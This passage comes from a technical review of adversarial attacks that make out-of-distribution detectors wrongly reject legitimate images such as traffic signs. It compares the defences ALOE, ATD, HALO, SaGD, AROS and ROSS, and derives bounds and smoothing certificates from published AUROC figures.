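Stoica and colleagues report ODIN's AUROC for CIFAR-100 at 4/255 inconsistently. The text gives 31.36% under PGD-min and 27.76% under PGD-max, while the table reverses them. The table is probably right. ODIN nudges inputs to raise their scores, which according to the paper gives it some protection against attacks that also raise scores, so its AUROC should be higher under PGD-max. At 8/255, it is also higher under PGD-max. The figure for false rejection is therefore most likely 27.76%, the table's PGD-min result.

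### Estimating a rejection rate from a published AUROC

Some of these figures imply a lower bound on a false-rejection rate, though none of them is such a rate. The calculation works only if the researchers attacked legitimate inputs alone. Let r be the share of clean legitimate inputs that the detector rejects, a the share of clean OOD inputs it accepts, and q the share of attacked legitimate inputs it still accepts. Let A₀ be the AUROC without an attack and A₁ the AUROC under attack.

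1. Consider all pairs of one attacked legitimate input and one OOD input. If the detector accepts the legitimate input and rejects the OOD input, the legitimate input has the higher score. Such pairs make up q(1 − a) of the total, so q(1 − a) ≤ A₁.
2. In the clean data, if the detector rejects the legitimate input and accepts the OOD input, the OOD input has the higher score. Therefore r · a ≤ 1 − A₀.
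3. The second inequality limits a, and the first then limits q. The false-rejection rate under attack is 1 − q.

For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test, A₀ is 0.995 and A₁ is 0.136. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, a is at most 0.005/0.05 = 10%. Then q is at most 0.136/0.9 = 15%, so the attack must have made the detector reject at least about 85% of the legitimate images.

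The same calculation gives at least 49% for OpenMax and at least 10% for MSP. The bound for MSP is weak because its clean AUROC of 97.5% is consistent with the detector accepting up to half of the clean OOD images, so the low figure is not evidence that MSP resists the attack.

Stoica and colleagues do not report clean results for the plain energy score on CIFAR-100, but their figure under attack is so low that a rough assumption about those results is enough. Even if the detector accepted 80% of clean OOD images, q would be at most 0.0211/0.2 = 10.6%, so PGD-min at 8/255 would make the detector reject at least 89% of legitimate images.

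For MSP on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, an AUROC of 48.73% barely narrows down the false-rejection rate. If the detector accepts half of the clean OOD images, about what Chen and colleagues found for their own network, the rate could be anything from 3% to 100%.

A high AUROC alone does not show that a detector is safe. In the worked example, the AUROC and the false-rejection rate under attack were both 100%. Researchers who have the individual scores can compute the false-rejection rate directly, and publishing it would be much more useful than publishing the AUROC alone.

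### Attacks on the classifier do not answer the question

Many papers describe a detector as adversarially robust after testing it on images altered to mislead the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish such tests from attacks on the detector itself, and their own tests attack the classifier.

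Their definition starts from Chen and colleagues' view that a change which preserves an image's meaning also preserves its distribution. They add a condition about attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's decision. If A(x) is the map for the clean image x and x′ is the altered image, they require

A(x) ≠ A(x′)

So on their account an adversarial example is an altered version of an in-distribution image to which the network responds by looking somewhere else.

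The extra condition does not help much to decide what a detector should accept. Almost any change to an image alters its attention map slightly, and the definition sets no minimum difference. The researchers also found that DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, left the maps very similar.

Lorenz and colleagues define the altered images as perturbed versions of in-distribution data, but when they test 16 detectors, they count rejecting these images as a success. An operator who needs altered signs to pass would have to count those rejections as errors.

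For their PGD attack on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, AUROC measures how well a detector separates clean images from altered ones. The Mahalanobis detector reaches 99.95%, and the researchers describe it as one of only two methods with even partial success. By the same kind of calculation as above, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would reject about 99% or more of the altered ones. MSP has an AUROC of 4.08%, so if it also rejected 5% of clean images, it would reject at most 4.3% of the altered ones.

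Judged by false rejections, the Mahalanobis detector is therefore the one that fails, even though the attacker was not trying to trigger it. However, the attack changed the predicted label of nearly every image, and rejecting an image is often better than acting on a wrong label. MSP's low rejection rate doesn't show that it would withstand an attack designed to trigger it, because this attack was not aimed at MSP.

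*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) confirms that such a test can be misleading for MSP, since attacks on the classifier tend to raise confidence. In an experiment on 14 models, the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones by MSP fell from 0.370 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 0.023 at 8/255. At the larger budget, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would reject at most 2.4% of the attacked ones, so a tester who used this attack to measure false rejections would conclude that attacks reduce them.

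Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD, a defended detector, in two ways. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.7% without an attack, 81.3% when they altered legitimate images to mislead the classifier, and 54.4% when they altered them to mislead the detector. Testing only the attack on the classifier would have missed nearly all of the drop to 54.4%.

Lorenz and colleagues also propose four levels of testing:

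- Level 1 uses strong attacks and avoids settings that weaken them.
- Level 2 moves to larger models and more realistic data, such as ImageNet.
- Level 3 asks for a strategy to counter the attack.
- Level 4 adds attacks that adapt to the defence, or altered OOD inputs that pass as in-distribution.

These steps are sensible, but the list explicitly describes only one kind of attack on the detector's decision, false acceptance. A detector could go through all four levels without anyone measuring how often an attacker can get a legitimate input rejected.

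### Tests with a fixed threshold

*TriScore* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs by distinguishing the usual FPR from the error rate at a fixed operating point. For a deployed detector, it sets the threshold so that 5% of held-out clean images are flagged as OOD, and uses this threshold to study attacks that adapt to the detector. However, its main benchmark attacks the ImageNet classifier and treats the altered images as OOD, so rejecting them again counts as a success for the detector.

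*TriScore* also defines FPR differently from Chen and colleagues. Three rates with similar descriptions are now in circulation:

| Rate | Which inputs it counts | How the tester sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FPR in Chen and colleagues | OOD inputs accepted | 95% of legitimate inputs pass |
| FPR in *TriScore* | legitimate inputs rejected | 95% of OOD inputs are rejected |
| False-rejection rate for an operator | attacked legitimate inputs rejected | fixed on clean legitimate inputs before the attack |

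*TriScore* also counts rejected legitimate inputs, as the operator's rate does, but it sets the threshold from the OOD scores. In the worked example, a threshold just above 0.6 would reject all OOD inputs and accept all attacked legitimate ones, so this FPR would also be 0% even though the deployed detector rejected everything.

The definition of FPR can change what a published figure means. Lorenz and colleagues tested an attack that can change a small square of the image by any amount, which is somewhat closer to a sticker than a pixel budget is. They report an FPR of 82.76% for MSP on CIFAR-10 and describe FPR as the share of samples wrongly recognised as in-distribution. By that description, the detector would have rejected the other 17% of altered images, over three times the clean rate. Under *TriScore*'s definition, the same number would mean that rejecting 95% of the altered images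 requires rejecting 83% of the clean ones. Both papers build on the OpenOOD benchmark, so the 17% needs checking against the code before anyone relies on it. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same whichever group counts as positive.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues define a successful attack by a fixed threshold, but their main results are AUROC values. They report these values separately for attacks on legitimate inputs, attacks on OOD inputs, and both together.

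The closest published figures may still be the rejection rates from Chen and colleagues' test of nine detectors. That test fixed the threshold on clean images and altered only legitimate ones, but it attacked the classifier rather than the detector. A benchmark that used the same set-up to attack the detector would fill this gap. It would not require a new method, since the researchers who attacked legitimate images separately already had the necessary scores.

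### What to record in a test

Until such a benchmark exists, a team has to measure the false rejection rate on its own detector. It helps to record the rate at several attack budgets, starting with zero, because the better detector at one budget may be worse at another. For example, a detector that rejects 5% of clean signs, 8% at 1/255 and 90% at 2/255 does better at 1/255 than one that rejects 5%, 30% and 40%, but much worse at 2/255.

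Evaluations also need to report results separately for each important class. If stop signs make up 2% of the test images, an attack that makes the detector reject all of them adds at most two percentage points to the overall false rejection rate.

Splitting the results by class leaves fewer images for each estimate. If a tester attacks 100 stop signs and none is rejected, the true rejection rate for that attack could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 signs and no rejections, the limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits assume independent photographs, so 100 frames of the same sign provide much less evidence than photographs of 100 different signs.

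It is also worth recording whether the classifier would have labelled each rejected image correctly. Suppose an attack gets 40% of images rejected, and the classifier would have mislabelled a quarter of those. All of these rejections count as false, but the detector discarded a correct label for only 30% of all images and blocked a wrong one for the other 10%.

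## Training a detector to resist

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while it is learning and train it on the altered images. Chen and colleagues used this idea in a defence called ALOE. It changes how the classifier learns, and the detector then accepts or rejects inputs using a standard score such as MSP or ODIN.

### How ALOE works

ALOE needs labelled legitimate images and, like outlier exposure, a large collection of unrelated images, or outliers. Training repeats these steps:

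1. For each legitimate image, PGD looks for the change within the budget that most lowers the probability of the correct label.
2. For each outlier, PGD looks for the change that moves the output furthest from equal probabilities for all classes.
3. A training step adjusts the network's weights so that altered legitimate images keep their correct labels and altered outliers get equal probabilities.

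As a formula, training looks for the weights that minimise

E[ max_δ −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · E[ max_δ −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(u + δ) ]

Here x is a legitimate image with label y, u is an outlier, K is the number of classes, E is the average over the training set, and every δ stays within ε. This is a min-max objective because the attack maximises the same losses that training minimises. Chen and colleagues set λ, the weight of the outliers, to 0.5.

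The searches slow training. With a budget of 1/255, each search takes two steps, so a batch needs about three gradient computations instead of one. By the same rule, a budget of 8/255 would need about ten.

The part of the objective about legitimate images bears directly on false rejection, at least for MSP. Let L be the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for an image x. The probability of the correct label then never falls below exp(−L), and neither does MSP. The detector therefore accepts every altered version of x if

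exp(−L) ≥ τ

With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts a correctly classified input only if its loss L is at most 0.105. Keeping the correct label is much easier than meeting this limit. For example, if the network gives an altered stop sign a 60% probability of "stop", the label is correct, but the loss is 0.51 and the detector rejects the image.

ALOE does not guarantee that L stays this small for every sign the car encounters, because PGD only approximates the worst change and training only lowers the average loss on the training images.

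### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with two reduced versions. ADV trains on attacked legitimate images and no outliers. AOE adds unattacked outliers. The table also includes ordinary outlier exposure, which trains on unattacked images of both kinds. For the test, they attacked both legitimate and OOD images with a budget of 1/255. All figures are percentages.

| Training | GTSRB, FPR | CIFAR-10, FPR | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
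|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 25.85 | 99.99 | 25.13 | 100.00 | 2.94 |
| ADV | 17.96 | 98.44 | 66.73 | 99.64 | 41.34 |
| AOE | 1.49 | 88.91 | 78.39 | 95.79 | 53.80 |
| ALOE | 0.66 | 53.99 | 91.26 | 92.01 | 61.20 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.69 | 41.59 | 92.69 | 88.50 | 66.61 |

On traffic signs, AOE achieves most of the improvement, and attacking the outliers as well only lowers the FPR from 1.49% to 0.66%. Attacking the outliers matters much more on CIFAR-10. With ODIN, ALOE reaches an AUROC of 92.69% on that dataset, compared with 34.29% for the best earlier method, outlier exposure with ODIN.

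The FPR figures are less encouraging, and they have a practical meaning for a team that uses ALOE. The team could attack a held-out set of legitimate images and set the threshold so that 95% of them still pass. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the detector would then accept fewer than 1% of altered OOD images on traffic signs, but 41.59% on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on CIFAR-100, even with ODIN. (The team would need fresh images, and preferably a stronger attack, to measure the false-rejection rate at the new threshold.)

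Larger budgets weaken the defence. At 4/255, ALOE with ODIN has an FPR of 13.85% on traffic signs and 78.46% on CIFAR-10.

Performance on clean inputs drops modestly at 1/255. Accuracy falls from 94.08% to 93.89% on CIFAR-10, which could be chance because the researchers trained each network only once, and from 75.26% to 71.62% on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs it falls from 99.33% to 98.91%, which raises the number of wrong labels per 10,000 signs from 67 to 109, although Chen and colleagues describe the accuracy as almost the same. Detection of clean OOD images also gets slightly worse on CIFAR-100, with an FPR of 61.99%, compared with 56.49% for outlier exposure.

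The table can't show how many false rejections ALOE prevents, because the test attacked both legitimate and out-of-distribution images. Outlier exposure and AOE differ only in whether training attacks the legitimate images, and AUROC on CIFAR-10 rises from 25.13% with outlier exposure to 78.39% with AOE. That gain could come from resisting either kind of attack. Training on altered legitimate images probably makes the network less sensitive to small changes in general, which would weaken both.

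### Attacking only the legitimate images

Azizmalayeri and colleagues later trained the same defences for a budget of 8/255 and tested them against an attacker who alters only legitimate images. They also included helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which uses no outliers. Ordinary adversarial training tends to push the boundaries between classes further from the training images than the budget requires, which lowers accuracy. HAT counters this by adding training images with the attack's change doubled. It gives each one the label that an ordinary network assigns to the image with the original, undoubled change.

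The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | MSP, no attack | MSP, legitimate images attacked | Mahalanobis, no attack | Mahalanobis, legitimate images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 73.5 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 42.9 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 78.9 | 57.2 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 70.9 | 36.1 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 36.9 |

With MSP, ALOE does best. Some of its lead comes from better separation before any attack, but the attack also lowers its AUROC less, by 18 points compared with 27 for ADV. Training on outliers therefore seems to help against false rejection too.

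With the Mahalanobis score, the same outliers appear to do harm, since AOE and ALOE both perform worse than ADV. On CIFAR-100 the pattern reverses, and ALOE with Mahalanobis reaches 51.6% under this attack while ADV reaches 27.8%. A defence that works with one score and dataset may not work with another, so a team has to test the combination it will deploy.

HAT is a strong alternative to ALOE when false rejections are the main concern. Under the same attack, it reaches 61.3% with OpenMax on CIFAR-10, not far below ALOE's best result, and 58.7% with Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100, higher than every version of ALOE. It also needs no outliers for training.

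Attacking only the outliers in training, as ATOM does, is a poor defence against attacks on legitimate inputs. ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 falls from 98.3% to 15.6% when the attacker alters legitimate images. By the same calculation as for undefended detectors, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would reject at least 76% of the attacked ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out the same weakness in ACET, an earlier defence that also attacks only the outliers in training.

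In a small experiment, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a network to separate in-distribution points from out-of-distribution (OOD) points in a plane, attacking one group at a time during training. Attacking the in-distribution points widened the accepted region around them. Attacking the OOD points tightened that region, which left the in-distribution points closer to rejection.

### ATD and HALO

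Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator), replaces the classifier's confidence with the output of a separate network. This discriminator, D, learns to output values near 1 for in-distribution inputs and near 0 for everything else. A classifier trained with HAT, with its last layer removed, first turns the image into a list of features f(x), which D takes as input.

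The discriminator learns to maximise

E[ log min_δ D(f(x + δ)) ] + α · E[ log(1 − max_δ D(f(u + δ))) ] + (1 − α) · E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Here G is a generator, a network that turns random noise z into fake features and learns to make the discriminator accept them. The fake features cover kinds of OOD input that the real outliers miss. The researchers set α to 0.5. They did not attack the fake features, because that worsened the results.

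ATD has a clear advantage over ALOE against false rejection because it trains against the attack itself. ATD's search lowers D, the score that the detector uses, whereas ALOE's search lowers the probability of the correct label.

ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 94.3% without an attack. At 8/255, it falls to 83.7% when the attacker alters only legitimate images, 86.2% when the attacker alters only OOD images and 69.3% when the attacker alters both. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 87.7%, 73.4%, 73.9% and 55.3%, in the same order. The attack on ATD took 100 steps, compared with 10 for the other defences, so the comparison does not favour ATD.

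Most of the protection comes from the HAT classifier's features. AUROC under the attack on legitimate images is only 26.3% when an ordinary classifier replaces the HAT one, but 74.1% when the HAT features are kept and the discriminator is trained without attacks. A team that already has a robust classifier could therefore get much of the benefit by training a small discriminator on top of it.

ATD needs real outliers (Azizmalayeri and colleagues used photographs of food) and a further OOD set to pick the best discriminator during training. It also lowers accuracy. When the researchers attacked the detector, the classifier labelled 84.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Chen and colleagues' ordinary network reached 94.08% on clean images. The two conditions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the loss in accuracy.

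Lyons Keenan and colleagues' HALO instead adapts TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. TRADES minimises

loss on the clean image + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is now the network's output and KL measures how far the output for the altered image departs from the output for the clean one. ALOE penalises an altered image that loses its correct label. TRADES penalises any change in the output, which seems closer to what an operator wants from a detector, namely that an image it accepts when clean stays accepted. HALO applies this principle to the detector's decision, trains on attacked inputs of both kinds, and adds a helper term like HAT's.

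Averaged over the datasets of the OpenOOD benchmark, HALO's AUROC exceeds that of the next best method by 3.15 points without an attack. Its lead is largest, at 8.99 points, against false-rejection attacks, which alter only legitimate inputs. The lead is 6.79 points when the attacker alters only OOD inputs and 5.44 when the attacker alters both. HALO weights each goal separately, so a team can give more weight to false rejections if they are the greater danger. Like ALOE, it needs a set of outliers.

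### Training without outlier images

Li and colleagues consider large outlier sets impractical, so their defence, SaGD, does not use them. During training, it attacks legitimate images with Jitter, which pushes the classifier's output away from the correct label and adds random noise to its own loss. The network maps each image onto two curved surfaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and learns to keep images of the same class close together. The OOD score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image.

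SaGD also changes how the network learns. Adversarial training tends to produce "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply, which Li and colleagues argue makes learning unstable. At each step, SaGD first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the update there. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

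Averaged over Li and colleagues' six test conditions with a budget of 8/255, SaGD has an FPR of 27.68% and an AUROC of 94.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.59% and 87.36% for ATD. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR is 49.87% for SaGD and 67.58% for ATD. SaGD's worst FPR on CIFAR-10 is 37.19%, under the fast gradient sign method.

That last result is a warning sign because a single-step attack harmed detection more than 10-step PGD, which left SaGD with an FPR of 28.69%. On CIFAR-100, PGD even improves detection slightly, lowering SaGD's FPR from 50.89% to 48.31%. One of the other attacks leaves both of ATD's CIFAR-100 figures unchanged.

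The most likely explanation is that these attacks targeted the label and not the OOD score, since they come from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how SaGD would withstand a deliberate false-rejection attack. Running PGD on the nearest-neighbour distance would settle the question.

SaGD's drawbacks are hard to judge because Li and colleagues' main results do not include label accuracy. It detects clean OOD images almost as well as the same network without the defence, with an FPR of 22.46% on CIFAR-10 compared with 21.60%. The choice of training attack matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD, the average FPR rose to 78.65%.

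Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, avoid outlier images in a different way. Their defence, AROS, works as follows:

1. Adversarial training on legitimate images produces a classifier. Its last layer is then discarded, and the rest turns each image into a vector.
2. A normal distribution describes the vectors of each class. Sampling from its improbable edges yields fake OOD vectors.
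3. A neural ordinary differential equation, dz/dt = h(z), moves each vector z gradually towards an equilibrium, a point where h(z) = 0. Training gives legitimate and fake OOD vectors separate equilibria.
4. A final layer converts the result into a probability that the input is OOD.

The intended effect resembles a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push. An equilibrium has this property (asymptotic stability, in Lyapunov's theory) if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of h have negative real parts. AROS's loss encourages a simpler condition that implies it, in which every diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. (As printed, one term of the loss rewards positive diagonal entries. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements AROS should check the code.)

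This theory does not provide a certificate. It guarantees a return to the equilibrium only from some neighbourhood around it, and nobody has computed the size of that neighbourhood. The loss also encourages the condition without enforcing it. Finally, the attacker changes the image, and the network in step 1 may turn a small change in the image into a large change in the vector.

This defence has the best measured results of any here. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked legitimate and OOD images together, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, AUROC fell from 88.2% to 80.1% at 8/255, and the FPR rose from 39.3% to 45.2%. A stronger, adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered AUROC to 76.4%. They did not attack legitimate images separately.

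AROS's results warrant some caution. Without the stability terms in the loss, its AUROC under attack is 17.6%, so nearly all of the robustness depends on them. With the stability terms but an ordinary classifier in step 1, it is 56.7%. ATD's AUROC with an ordinary classifier was only 2.9% under a similar attack, though on different OOD sets. The differential equation may undo large disturbances, but it may also hide the gradients that the attack needs. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, which makes hidden gradients less likely but doesn't rule them out.

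### How earlier defences fared in later tests

A short search found no attack on AROS by other researchers. Its predecessors did considerably worse when other researchers tested them. ALOE's AUROC of 92.69% on CIFAR-10 was for a budget of 1/255. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and attacked it at 8/255, its AUROC was 28.7% with MSP. ATD's score fell from 69.3% to 37.1% when Mirzaei and Mathis used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. They also measured 37.8% for *RODEO*, a defence that generates its own outliers.

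Harder conditions explain much of this. CIFAR-100 looks far more like CIFAR-10 than handwritten digits do, and ATD's original test included digits among its OOD sets. Teams promoting competing defences ran all of these tests, and Mirzaei and Mathis's appears to contain a copying error, because on two of the OOD sets ALOE and ATD each have exactly the same scores with CIFAR-10 as with CIFAR-100. Still, it seems wise to expect AROS and HALO to lose some of their lead once someone tries hard to break them.

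Testing a defence with an attack designed for it can reveal some of its weakness early. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which covers a related task, describes an attack that accounts for the random image shifts in its own defence. In most cases, this attack lowered AUROC by 5 to 10 points more than ordinary PGD did.

### Choosing a defence

If a supplier provides the network and will not retrain it, none of these methods applies directly. One option is to smooth the score, as Stoica and colleagues do. Another, used in *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), is to measure nearest-neighbour distances between features from a network that someone else has trained to be robust.

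If retraining is possible, the choice depends largely on whether the team can collect realistic outliers. For traffic signs, these might be billboards, shop fronts and mailboxes. On GTSRB, unattacked outliers brought most of the benefit, so I would start with AOE and move to ALOE or HALO if false acceptance remains a problem. Without such outliers, HAT is the simpler option and AROS the more ambitious one. I would not choose SaGD for a safety-critical system until someone has attacked its score directly.

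The choice of which images to attack during training should depend on which error is more dangerous. In a system like SMIRK, where a false rejection suppresses braking, attacks on legitimate images are essential, and the weight on outliers should be no higher than necessary. Where a rejection leads to a safe fallback, a team can give attacked outliers more weight.

The protection can also differ widely between classes. In *RODEO*'s test on pictures of clothes, AUROC under PGD ranged from 71.4% to 98.4% depending on which class counted as in-distribution.

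Training against pixel changes of limited size may do little to protect a detector from ordinary disturbances. In Mirzaei and Mathis's tests, random noise lowered ALOE's AUROC from 78.8% to 54.5%, although its average over 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, was 71.5%. AROS did better, averaging 81.8%. None of these defences trains on stickers or dirt, so a team that needs its detector to accept dirty or stickered signs should add correctly labelled photographs of such signs to the legitimate training images.

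## Smoothing the score and proving that an input stays accepted

A team that cannot retrain its network can still change how the detector computes the score. The detector can add random noise to many copies of an image, score each one and take the median. PGD looks for a point where the score is low, but a neural network's score may be high again a short distance away. If most of the noisy copies land outside the low-scoring region, the median stays high.

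Smoothing helps much less when the score falls steadily in one direction. In the earlier two-class linear example, changing each value by one brightness step lowered the logit difference from 4 to 0.39. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every value, only about 14% of the noisy copies of the attacked image would reach 90% confidence, so a detector that uses the median score would still reject the image.

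### How ROSS scores an image

Stoica and colleagues call their smoothed detector ROSS. It works with any base score, such as MSP, energy or fDBD:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about 25 brightness steps, which a person would see as grain.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, S_med.
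4. Compute the median absolute deviation, σ_med, which is the median distance between the 25 scores and S_med. A small value means that the score is stable under noise.
5. Compare S_med with a cut-off S₉₅, the fifth percentile of S_med on held-out legitimate images. If S_med is below the cut-off, it is the final score. If it is above, ROSS adds a bonus for stability:

S_ROSS = S₉₅ + (S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ_med), with λ = 0.05

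For example, if the cut-off is 5 and the median is 6, an image with σ_med = 0.1 gets a final score of 6.5, while an image with σ_med = 0.5 gets 6.1. The bonus should help because the scores of OOD images tend to vary more under noise. The cut-off is there because some OOD images have low but very stable scores.

At the threshold S₉₅, the bonus cannot change a decision because it raises only scores that are already above S₉₅. The detector therefore falsely rejects exactly the same inputs as it would with the plain median. With GEN, a base score related to entropy, the bonus lowers the FPR on clean CIFAR-10 data from 53.79% to 45.77%, but only because the threshold used to compute the FPR is slightly above S₉₅.

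### Results in both directions

The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10, in percent, for the fDBD score with and without ROSS.

| Budget | Legitimate images attacked: fDBD | Legitimate images attacked: ROSS | OOD images attacked: fDBD | OOD images attacked: ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.23 | 80.98 | 69.51 | 81.02 |
| 4/255 | 58.89 | 74.34 | 43.52 | 74.58 |
| 8/255 | 35.54 | 59.10 | 17.86 | 58.81 |

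ROSS protects about equally well in both directions, and the gain at 8/255 is large, but an AUROC of 59% is still close to chance. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ROSS on fDBD reaches only 42.59% when the attacker alters legitimate images, which is worse than chance.

These figures also put a rough upper limit on the false rejections from this attack. On clean data, the detector accepts 40.31% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate ones. Every rejected legitimate image scores below all of those accepted OOD images, so the false-rejection rate times 0.403 cannot exceed 1 − AUROC. The attack therefore made the detector reject at most about 47% of legitimate images at 2/255 and at most about 64% at 4/255. The calculation gives no useful limit at 8/255.

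ROSS is not clearly the best choice for a team that worries only about false rejection. PRO, an earlier method, searches around each image for a low score and uses that as the final score. On fDBD, it reaches 82.65% at 2/255 when the attacker alters legitimate images, slightly more than ROSS. It is weaker at larger budgets and gives little protection when the attacker alters OOD images (19.62% at 8/255).

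### What the noise costs on clean inputs

More noise makes OOD detection worse when there is no attack. Stoica and colleagues compare four noise levels but do not report a result without an attack for the unsmoothed detector. The next table gives their AUROC, in percent, for ROSS on the GEN score with CIFAR-10.

| Noise | No attack | Legitimate images attacked, 2/255 | Legitimate images attacked, 8/255 | OOD images attacked, 8/255 |
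|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 79.34 | 44.82 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 80.69 | 54.90 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.75 | 56.85 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 58.87 | 55.80 | 50.46 |

They chose 0.1 and describe the loss on clean inputs as minimal, but raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 lowers AUROC by more than six points and raises the FPR from 32.19% to 45.77%. If false rejection is the main danger, 0.05 looks like the better setting, because it protects legitimate images about as well as 0.1 and reduces performance on clean data much less. The extra noise at 0.1 mostly helps against false acceptance.

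Computing time may be a smaller problem. On a desktop graphics card, ROSS took 11.43 ms per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.6 ms for plain MSP. The gap is small because the card processes the 25 copies together. But these images are tiny, and a car's computer already busy with large camera frames would probably slow down much more.

### Whether the attack took the smoothing into account

According to the paper's supplement, the main tests attack only the base score because the plain gradient is more precise at such low noise. In earlier work cited there, averaging gradients over noisy copies helped only when the noise was 0.5 or more.

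Stoica and colleagues also ran an attack that does average gradients in this way, but it was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They ran it only at 4/255 and against a version of ROSS with 5 copies instead of 25. If the search works properly, an attack on the deployed score should be at least as strong as an attack on a stand-in, so the weaker result may just mean that the gradients were too noisy. An attacker could fix this by averaging over hundreds of copies. Until someone tries that, the AUROC of 59% is best read as an upper estimate.

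### A certificate against false rejection

Unlike most defences, smoothing allows a proof that an input stays accepted. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) derived the necessary bound in *Detection as Regression*, for networks that locate objects in images. They smooth with the median rather than the mean because a bound on the mean requires scores with a known minimum and maximum. Their result therefore also applies to unbounded scores such as energy.

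Suppose a share q of all possible noisy copies of an image score below the threshold τ. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The share below τ can then rise to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The median falls below τ only if this share passes one half. The detector therefore accepts every altered version of the image if

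q < Φ(−ε/σ)

In other words, the score at the percentile Φ(−ε/σ) must lie above the threshold.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 1/255 produces a change of Euclidean length ε = √3,072/255 = 0.217. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, ε/σ is 2.17 and Φ(−2.17) is 1.5%. To prove that the image stays accepted, the 1.5th percentile of its noisy scores must be above the threshold. This is much stricter than the condition for normal acceptance, which only requires the median to be above the threshold.

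In the linear example, noise of 0.1 would put about 14% of the copies of the clean image below 90% confidence. This is far more than 1.5%, so there is no certificate. This is the correct result, because the attack succeeds.

### How many copies a proof needs

The tester can't score every possible noisy copy, so they have to estimate q from a sample. If q were 1.5% or more, the chance that 200 random copies all pass would be at most about 5%. So if all 200 pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the certificate holds. If one copy fails, the tester needs a sample of about 320 copies for the same confidence.

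ROSS's 25 copies are too few for this. Even if all 25 pass, q could still be as high as 11.3%, so the proof covers only changes with a length of up to 0.12. That is 0.56 of a brightness step on every value, or a full step on about 950 of the 3,072 values. The robustness ROSS shows at 2/255 and above is therefore only empirical.

The number of copies needed grows extremely fast with the budget. The table covers the case where every copy passes and the tester wants 95% confidence.

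| Noise | Copies for 1/255 | Copies for 2/255 | Copies for 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 430,000 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.1 | 200 | 430,000 | out of reach |
| 0.25 | 15 | 72 | 12,000 |

Noise of 0.25 makes proofs easy to obtain, but ROSS on the GEN score then hardly separates legitimate from OOD images, even without an attack. The problem is worse for larger images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so changing every value by one step produces a change seven times as long, and the noise would have to be seven times as strong for the same proof.

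All these numbers assume that the noise is added to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, but Stoica and colleagues do not state the scale. Many programs first divide the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.1 added after that step would be only about 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale, too little for any proof at 1/255. Anyone who adapts the method should check the scale in the code.

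The certificate also covers only small changes to the input. A length of 0.217 is too short to include a change of 56 brightness steps in a single colour value, let alone the addition of a sticker.

The guarantee applies to the median over all possible noise, not to the median of the 25 noisy copies that the detector draws in service. If an attack leaves 60% of noisy copies above the threshold, the true median passes, but a sample of 25 will still lead to a rejection about 15% of the time. A team can require a larger margin, such as at least 80% of copies passing after any allowed change. Random sampling then causes a false rejection in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, but proving the 80% margin at 1/255 takes about 2,300 copies per image.

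### Using the certificate

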